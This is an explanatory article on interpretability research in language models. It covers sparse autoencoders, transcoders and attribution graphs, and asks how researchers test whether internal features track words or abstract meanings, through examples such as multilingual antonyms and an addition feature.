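# Abstract features in language models: in-context learning, chain-of-thought and plan-like internal states

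## What sparse features are and how they are tested

Abstract features are units of a language model's internal activity that respond to a meaning, a task or a stage of processing across many different wordings. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have reported such features for inferring a task from a few examples, for reasoning step by step, and for a word that the model will not write until the end of a line. They find the features with small auxiliary networks that break a model's internal numbers into simpler parts, and they test them by changing those parts and observing how the output changes. Most of the parts found this way are surface features, which respond to a particular word or short phrase. Abstract and surface features are hard to tell apart because text that contains reasoning also contains the words people use when they reason.

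### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, appends one of them and starts again. Today's models are nearly all transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,304 of them in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google), and then updates that vector layer by layer. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes whatever has collected at each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates for token $t$ in layer $l$ as

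$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, units that work side by side within the attention part. Both lines have the same shape: the old vector plus something new. No part overwrites the vector, so at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have added since. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

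An activation is the vector a model computes at one token and one layer. The model writes one token at a time, but an activation may carry information that only becomes useful many words later. Claims about planning depend on this possibility, which exists because attention at a later position can retrieve what a layer stored at an earlier one.

### Why single neurons looked like the wrong unit

Individual neurons, the hidden units inside an MLP, can be hard to interpret, even though they are the obvious thing to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer would learn very little from knowing that it was active.

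The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular weighted combination of many neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more directions that are almost at right angles than it has dimensions, and these directions interfere with each other only slightly. This works as long as few concepts are present at any one token. Recovering the concepts then means finding more directions than there are dimensions, which has no unique solution unless one assumes that only a few directions are in use at a time.

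### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds in that assumption. It is a small network with one hidden layer, much wider than the activation it reads, and its training pushes it to rebuild each activation from a handful of hidden units. Those units are the features, and together they form a dictionary. In the design that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, tried on Gemma 2 9B, an encoder computes the feature values $f$ from the activation $x$, and a decoder turns them back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

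$$f(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU is a threshold: it passes a number through unchanged if the number exceeds $\theta$ and returns zero otherwise. Each feature has its own threshold. It also has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the direction it reads from the model, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction it writes. Training minimises

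$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the active features and charges $\lambda$ for each.

In a simple example, an activation has two numbers, (0.9, 2.1), and there are two features, one along each axis, with no biases and a threshold of 1. The encoder computes 0.9 for the first feature and 2.1 for the second. The first is below the threshold, so it is set to zero, and the decoder returns (0, 2.1). The loss is the squared error, 0.81, plus λ for the one active feature. Keeping both features would reduce the error to zero but raise the penalty to 2λ, so dropping the first gives a lower loss whenever λ exceeds 0.81. Because the activation did have a component of 0.9 along the first feature, a feature value of zero shows only that the feature was below the threshold, not that it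 was absent.

Earlier SAEs used a plain ReLU, which zeroes only negative numbers, and penalized the sum of the feature values (the L1 penalty), whereas the newer design penalizes the number of active features. The L1 penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate how strongly a feature is present. With a penalty of λ per unit, the best value for the second feature in the example is 2.1 − λ/2 instead of 2.1. A separate threshold determines whether a feature is on without shrinking its value.

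An SAE's training loss has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that a description with few active parts will use the model's own parts, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The paper used artificial activations of 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known directions, some common and many rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values, recovered 43%. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

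Researchers now also dispute whether dictionaries were ever needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition, and estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activity, taken separately) have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write rather than what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest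 92.2% of expert neuron activations in one Qwen model and found that its loss rose by only 2.9%.

Other evidence supports using dictionaries. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token when the rise in loss was held at 2.9%. Within each of the four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 to 286,000 in the largest. That is too many for anyone to read, even if each neuron is clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, places the compression in the residual stream, where many SAEs are applied. The case for dictionaries is still weaker than it looked in 2023, but the dispute is mostly about whether researchers could have used simpler units. If an experiment shows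 that changing a dictionary feature changes the output, that result is valid even if simpler units would have worked.

### Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

While an SAE describes a state of the model, a transcoder imitates a step of its computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input. It uses the same formulas as an SAE, except that the error term compares the transcoder's output with $\text{MLP}(x)$. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to use transcoders because they make connections between features easy to compute. At a given token, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. The dot product is the same for every input. They also labelled 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M,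 a small open model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Among those with a clear pattern, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to fire on a single token whatever the context.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the predicted output at layer $\ell$ as

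$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. One feature can thus do work that would otherwise take a chain of near-copies. When the team replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with its largest CLT, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had left out the easy prompts, those where the model was already more than 80% confident, but a stand-in that disagrees half the time is still a rough one.

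An attribution graph uses the CLT to show the steps behind one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the CLT failed to capture. An edge from one feature to another has a weight equal to the first feature's activation times its linear effect on the second. To make these effects linear, the researchers freeze the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. The graph therefore shows information that moved between tokens, but not why attention moved it. Full graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. A person then groups related features by hand.

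*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". There is also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, so the published cases are a selection of successes.

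### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features that are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers first run a large body of text through the model and read the passages where the feature is most active. Then they look at which tokens the feature promotes, by taking the dot product of its decoder direction with each token's unembedding vector. The passages are usually more useful for naming features near the input, where many respond to one word, while the promoted tokens are usually more useful near the output, where many features promote one word. Features in the middle layers are the most likely to need an abstract label and the hardest to name. For these, Ameisen and colleagues also use a feature's neighbours in the graph. They found that labels written by people were generally more reliable than automated ones.

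Bricken and colleagues examined one feature in detail. The texts that activated it most strongly were in Arabic script, and it promoted tokens that encode Arabic characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens where the feature was active. That second share ranged from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongest, so a researcher who reads only the top texts would miss the weaker, less specific activations. The feature also missed some text that its label covers. It stayed off at the Arabic definite article, where a different feature was active instead. Bricken and colleagues had picked this case because a script is easy to define. Labels such as "planning" or "self-correction" lack a boundary that can be checked in the same way.

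So a label is a hypothesis about a feature, based on its clearest examples. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with versions in which some part stayed at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs. The small gap is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears, because the altered versions still learned their remaining parts. In one version, the decoder directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which let each vector have a perpendicular component of up to 0.6 of its length, in any direction. Still, readable labels are clearly easy to get, and they do not show that the model itself uses the feature.

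### What the tests can show

The weakest evidence for a feature's label is correlation, meaning that the feature is more active on one kind of text than on another. Nearly every investigation starts with it. Correlation can rule out a label but cannot establish one, because kinds of text differ in many ways at once, especially in vocabulary. It also does not show that the model uses the feature. An SAE learns only from activations, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, its features could in theory reflect structure in the training text that the model does not use.

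A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as the word that will end the current line. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but this is not enough to show planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the task requires no plan. Probes can also detect information that the model never uses.

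Rewording tests whether a feature follows the meaning of a text or its specific words. The researcher either paraphrases the text or puts the words associated with the feature into a text with a different meaning. A feature that stops activating under paraphrase was probably responding to surface wording. If it stays active, it has passed only for the wordings tried and may still be following the topic or layout. This test also doesn't show that the model relies on the feature.

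For that, researchers have to intervene. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, use a standard measure, the indirect effect of a component $a$ on some output measure $m$ for input $x$:

$$\text{IE}(m; a) = m\big(x \mid do(a = a')\big) - m(x)$$

The experimenter sets the component to a new value $a'$, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much the output changes. The main methods differ in how they choose $a'$.

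Steering adds a direction to the activations or scales a feature up or down. The direction may be a single feature's or, as with task vectors, an average over many prompts. If scaling up a feature for a word makes the model write that word, the feature's direction can produce that behaviour. But the model may not normally produce it that way, particularly if the change is far larger than any that occurs naturally. Random features are a useful control. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied by five the features they took to represent a planned word, the model's grammar improved in cases where it depended on that word. Multiplying random features did not improve it.

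Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero. If the behaviour suffers, the model was relying on the component for something, but not necessarily for what its label describes. Ablation can also make an important component look minor. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup components that become active when researchers disable the usual ones and that made up for around 70% of the lost effect in one study.

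Activation patching is more selective because the new value comes from another real run of the model. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves an activation from the Louvre run, inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. The prompts share their language and grammar, so any effect has to come from the landmark. Putting activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the behaviour needs them. If an output requires two components together, restoring either one alone does nothing, but breaking either one does damage. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the output back, but breaking only one does no damage. *Towards Best Practices of Activation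 Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that results can change with the output measure and the way the researcher corrupts the prompt, and that some corruptions seem to push a model into states it never normally enters.

The Dallas example is the most convincing use of interventions. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the "say a capital" features hardly changed, as expected from the graph. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. They give the most weight to such changes in the final answer, because their intervention method guarantees some of the agreement between features inside the model.

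Even a clear causal effect does not establish what a feature represents. For example, suppressing a feature that only tracks the word "therefore" can change an answer. On a benchmark of targeted edits, the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72, so useful edits do not require a dictionary that has found the model's own units. A claim that a model has an abstract state and acts on it needs both interventions, to test whether the model uses a direction, and changes of wording, to test what the direction represents.

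## Features that follow a word and features that follow a meaning

Many features in a sparse dictionary behave much like a text search. A single-token feature is active on one token wherever it occurs. An n-gram feature is active only on a short sequence, such as "York" straight after "New". A token-in-context feature is active on one token, but only in one kind of text. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described such features in their one-layer model, including some for the word "the" in mathematical writing. A feature like that carries some information about meaning because it separates mathematics from other subjects, but the token and the subject are enough to predict most of its activity.

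An abstract feature has to stay active when the words change. Researchers can look for this in thousands of features at once by measuring how much of each feature's activity falls on a few tokens. They can also check whether a single feature is active in texts that lack its usual words, which is slower but gives much better evidence.

### Measuring dependence on tokens

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used two statistical measures to decide which layers to study. Both start from how a feature's activation is distributed over the distinct tokens in a body of text. If $A_t$ is the feature's total activation on token $t$, then that token's share is $p_t = A_t / \sum_s A_s$. The token concentration ratio adds up the shares of the 30 tokens that activate the feature most:

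$$C = \sum_{t \in \text{top } 30} p_t$$

The other measure is the entropy of the shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $N$ distinct tokens, the usual scaling is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N} \sum_{t} p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that is active only on the token "Wait" has a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0. If there are 300 distinct tokens, a feature whose activation is spread evenly over all of them has a concentration of 0.1 and an entropy of 1.

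Ma and colleagues computed both measures at every layer of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, using dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on the residual stream. The text was s1K, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions. Features in the middle layers had lower concentration and higher entropy than those in the early or late layers, and the other models in the study showed a similar pattern. This makes the middle layers the best place to look for abstract features.

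Neither measure detects meaning. A feature that responds to any capitalised word would have low concentration and high entropy but still be a surface feature. The scores also depend on the text. A feature for geometry will look more concentrated in a corpus where every geometry problem uses the same few terms. Ma and colleagues therefore used the measures only for screening. When they later inserted a few associated words into ordinary text, 45–90% of their candidate "reasoning" features became active, even though the candidates came from middle-to-late layers.

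### Features from an untrained network

If a feature reflects something a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should not have it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to standard SAE methods by training SAEs normally on language models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues had instead kept parts of the SAE random and left the language model intact.

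They used the open Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made three untrained versions of each. The first kept the trained embeddings, the starting vectors for the tokens, and randomised everything else. The second randomised the embeddings too, and the third used Pythia's weights from before the first training step. In all three, a given token always had the same starting vector. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so two occurrences of "cat" started from unrelated vectors.

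They drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote an explanation of each feature based on passages that activated it. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

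In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher, as Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer model. So the score seems to become less informative as models grow. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern in the two models where the researchers tried it. In Pythia-1B, even SAEs that were much too small to reconstruct the activations well received similar interpretability scores.

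The passages help explain the result. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model before training, a feature at layer 12 was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, equipment for medical students or running shoes. In a version with all its weights randomised, a layer-20 feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". Llama gave this feature an abstract label, people or entities with authority or possessions, although it detects one token. Automated descriptions can easily go beyond the evidence in this way.

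Random weights scramble a token's vector, but they scramble it in the same way each time. Suppose that an activation $x$ is a sum of a few directions, so that $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is as sparse as before, and a new dictionary can still recover it. A transformer also has nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues saw signs that random MLPs make their input look even sparser. They do not determine whether random transformers mainly preserve this structure or add to it.

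Entropy over tokens better separated the trained and untrained models. In trained models it rose with depth, so features in later layers depended less on any one token. In untrained models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. In Gemma, it fell again in the late layers. The two groups' results may disagree about late layers because they used different models or different samples of text. The control had high entropy at every layer, but only because its tokens had no stable vectors to detect, and its explanations were poor.

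High entropy can therefore come from noise, and a feature that follows a single word can have a good explanation. Among the untrained models' features, those that covered a wider range of tokens usually had worse explanations. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and that a short explanation still predicted well. These features are the best statistical candidates for abstract features.

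Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show what the SAEs have found, but not that SAEs fail on trained models. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that other methods, including probes and some causal analyses, can also yield plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend that researchers test each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis. For a supposedly abstract feature, the natural alternative is that it only responds to a list of words.

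### One concept in three languages

Translating a prompt replaces nearly every token but keeps the meaning, so if a feature stays active across translations, most lists of words can't explain its activity. Lindsey and colleagues used translation in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which they had a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and it answered each time in the language of the prompt.

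The attribution graphs for the three prompts looked much alike. In each, features for the idea of an antonym and features for smallness led to features that promote words for "large". Other features tracked the language of the prompt, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text, and helped select the French or Chinese word. The researchers grouped 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. The three languages therefore shared more active features than highly influential ones.

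To test this account, they replaced one part of the computation at a time with features from another prompt.

| Part replaced | Original features | New features | Where | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | antonym | synonym, from an English prompt | final token, middle layers | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word to operate on | size | temperature, from an English prompt about "hot" | the word "small", early layers | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
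| Language | the prompt's own | another language | final token, first few layers | the same opposite in the new language |

The first two replacements are the most informative because the new features came from English prompts. When the "synonym" features were added to the French prompt, the model gave a French synonym. If those features had only promoted English words such as "little", the model should have produced an English word. The features determined the operation, and other parts of the model determined the language of the answer.

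To swap the operation, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation on the English synonym prompt. The answer changed at about four times that activation, and this threshold was fairly similar in all three languages. The experiment shows that, at those strengths, the features can direct the model to a synonym in any of the three languages. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally finds synonyms, when the features are four to six times less active. The features probably weren't just pushing the model towards a particular word, since they led to different words in different languages. The swap also did more than reverse the antonym direction, since every pair of synonym and antonym features had encoder directions with a positive dot product, and the lowest dot product between their decoder directions was only slightly negative.

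In the swap from "small" to "hot", many of the features active on "small" seemed to respond only to that word. Lindsey and colleagues chose the features that captured size because they had the most influence on the answer in the graph. The model evidently had both word-specific and more general features for the same token, and the more general ones mattered more on this task.

Three prompts about one adjective are a small sample, so the researchers also measured how often features are shared across translated text. They took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, they listed the features that were active anywhere in one version, $A$, and those active anywhere in its translation, $B$. The overlap at a given layer is

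$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each version activates 100 features and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or a third. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features are active in almost any text.

Features at the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, and those in the middle were shared more often. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma using token entropy, a measure that has little in common with this one. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. The increase was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet, where shared spellings could have helped least.

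The overlap measure counts a feature as shared if it is active anywhere in both versions, even if it responds to a numeral or a name that the translator left unchanged. It also counts features for the general topic, which may contribute little to what the model does with the paragraph. The measure therefore supports the claim that features shared between languages are common in the middle layers, but not the claim that most of them work like the antonym features.

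### An addition feature outside arithmetic

The other strong example in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from addition. When the model computes 36 + 59, its graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, through features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other works out the last digit, using an important feature that Lindsey and colleagues write as "_6 + _9", where the blank stands for any digits. This feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for a sum that ends in 5. Combining "about 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95.

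To see what such features respond to, the researchers ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign. The plots help distinguish the "_6 + _9" feature from one that only predicts a 5, which would also be active for 2 + 3 or 71 + 34. The graph contains a separate feature for sums that end in 5.

The "_6 + _9" feature also activates strongly on ordinary text with no plus sign, which these 10,000 prompts alone would not show. One of the passages that activated it most was a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements, where the feature was active just before the minute at which an observation period ended. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and this one had started at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45 (6 + 39).

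Another passage was a list of academic references, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, from 1995. The feature was active just before the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The number 1959 is not in the text, so no list of tokens or n-grams could describe this activity. The model had to supply the number from what it had learned about the journal, and the graph for this prompt does contain features for journals founded around 1960.

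Interventions confirmed that the model uses the feature here. Suppressing it changed the predicted year, mostly through its influence on the features for the sum. When the researchers replaced "_6 + _9" with the "_9 + _9" feature, the prediction moved from 1995 to 1998, which fits a last digit computed from 9 + 9 = 18. This result is more specific than a drop in accuracy because the wrong answer matched the new feature's label.

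The model can also use the result of an addition without writing it down. Given the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, it correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 still promote the answer "9", but other features detect that the expression has another step and trigger a path that multiplies 9 by 3. The same addition features can provide either a final answer or an intermediate value.

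The addition case also shows a limitation of the statistical measures. Computing them for "_6 + _9" only at the equals signs of the arithmetic prompts would give a token concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0, the same values as for a single-token feature. Finding out what the feature does would require more varied text.

It is less clear how often the feature is active without any addition. Lindsey and colleagues report that the passages they looked at where it was active often contained a reason to expect a number ending in 5. They give no error rate, and they do not know how the model detects that a table or a reference calls for addition. The example is best read as proof that a feature this general can exist.

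### Where English stays the default

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's multilingual features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French or Chinese counterparts. Answers in languages other than English relied more on additional features that each promote one word in one language.

Features for the opening quotation mark show the same asymmetry. In the French and Chinese prompts, these features helped select an answer in that language. The corresponding English features had only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features for saying "large". They worked mainly by suppressing features that would have suppressed the English word. The model therefore tends to produce English unless something changes that.

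Researchers had disagreed about whether multilingual models "think in English". The results from Haiku support an intermediate answer. Features in the middle layers represent meanings shared by several languages, but their connections to the output favour English. An abstract feature can therefore be active on the same concept in every language and still have different effects in each.

### What attribution graphs miss

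The antonym example also exposed the cost of freezing the attention patterns in an attribution graph. An attention head's contribution to the current token is roughly

$$\sum_{s} \alpha_s\, W x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the activation at an earlier token $s$, $\alpha_s$ is the weight the head gives it, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. With every $\alpha_s$ frozen, the graph can show how a change in $x_s$ would affect the answer, but a feature may also act by changing $\alpha_s$, so that the head reads from a different token.

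The antonym features seem to lead to "large" mainly by influencing where attention heads look, and the graph has no edge for this influence. Lindsey and colleagues drew a dotted line there and called the case a kind of counterexample to their own approach. They could tell that the missing influence was real because swapping the antonym features changed the model's answer.

This weakness matters more for abstract features than for surface ones. A feature that detects a word can promote a related word directly, and the graph will show the connection. But a feature for an operation such as "find the opposite" has to control what the model does with other information, and attention is an obvious way to do that. Ranking features by their influence in a graph, as Lindsey and colleagues did to choose the size features, may therefore underestimate the features that direct a computation.

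### How far features depend on the dictionary

Another dictionary for the same model could divide its activity into different features from the ones in these examples. A small dictionary might have one feature that responds to all animals. A larger one has room for separate features for dogs, cats and horses, and the general feature may disappear. Researchers call this feature splitting. A dictionary may therefore lack an abstract feature even when the model has the concept. The dictionaries that Ma and colleagues used for Gemma, with 16,384 features per layer, differ greatly in size and design from the 30-million-feature transcoder for Haiku.

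Absorption is a subtler problem caused by the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents the word "dog" by adding a direction for animals, $a$, to a direction for dogs, $d$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction can reconstruct $a + d$ exactly, but it has to activate both features, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary whose "dog" feature writes the whole sum $a + d$ can do the same with that feature alone, for a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary. Its "animal" feature is active on "cat" and "horse" but not on "dog", although the model's representation of "dog" still includes the animal direction.

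A researcher who saw that gap could easily conclude that the feature is not about animals. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature had a similar gap at the definite article, where it was off. Absorption tends to hurt general features most, because they apply together with more specific ones, and so it can make a model look less abstract than it is.

The training loss of an ordinary SAE also treats every token separately, so it makes no distinction between a feature that stays active through a whole paragraph and one that switches on and off from word to word. Meanings such as a topic or a tone of voice last for many tokens, so one way to favour them is to reward features that stay steady across neighbouring tokens. Another is to train on averages over longer stretches of text, where much of what changes from word to word cancels out. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents preliminary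 work on "turn-averaged" SAEs. But an abstract feature can also be brief. The "_6 + _9" feature in the astronomical table matters at the one token where the model needs a sum, and a dictionary that strongly favoured steady features might well miss it.

### Whether neurons would do as well

The simplest way to avoid the many choices that dictionaries introduce is to work without them. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP's output vector, after its final matrix multiplication. The network applies its nonlinear function to each of the MLP's hidden units separately, which gives them a special status as units that the numbers in the output vector lack.

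Their main test used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers selected a set of neurons, the circuit $C$, and replaced the activation of every other neuron by its average over many inputs. They measured how much of the model's preference survived:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

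Here $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one, averaged over the test sentences. $M$ is the intact model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves the model's whole preference for the correct form. Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With an improved method for ranking neurons, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness, and setting only those 200 to their average values removed almost all of the preference.

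Subject–verb agreement is a grammatical task, so it shows little about abstract concepts. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the Dallas example, again in Llama rather than Claude. They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer "Austin" and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with their transcoder, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

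The agreement between two models and two methods is good evidence that the intermediate step is not an artefact of the transcoder. The matching groups make this evidence look stronger than it is, because people chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions, and the other 234 also influenced the answer. Steering one of the six groups, "state", did not change the model's top answer.

The neurons in this circuit vary in how closely they follow words. The group for "capital" includes an English-specific neuron at layer 3 and a multilingual one at layer 4. In the "say Austin" group, one neuron promotes words that end in "un", according to its automated description. Llama's own neurons thus include both surface and abstract units, as Lindsey and colleagues saw in Haiku's dictionary.

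A neuron that follows a word can easily be mistaken for one that follows a meaning, because it can be active in very different texts that share the same next word. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that is active in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about John, the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it promotes the token "John". Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to have two unrelated functions, or perhaps a very abstract one. Its automated description, which was based on when the neuron is active, does not mention the name. High entropy over input tokens would not reveal that a feature follows the next word, so researchers also have to check the feature's output.

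Some neurons fit neither category neatly. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain the string "iy". Cammarata calls this growth by related offshoots "recursive generalization" and thinks it explains most neurons that appear to mix unrelated things. If so, many neurons will respond partly to a wording and partly to its meaning, and a researcher who tests only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may see only one of the two.

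Tigges and colleagues gave a language model short descriptions of neurons and asked it to predict which passages would activate them. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test does little to separate neurons that follow a word from neurons that follow a meaning, because random text usually lacks both the relevant words and the relevant meaning. Keyword search is a more useful comparison. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search by keywords or similarity, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. So at least some neurons capture more than a word list does.

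This evidence doesn't show that neurons are the right units for every abstract state. As Arora and colleagues acknowledge, researchers still have to group the neurons in a circuit before it is easy to interpret. A dictionary does part of that grouping during training, but it introduces splitting and absorption. With neurons, the researcher does the grouping afterwards and can just as easily choose groups that fit an expected explanation.

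## Few-shot learning: features that recognise and carry out a task in Gemma

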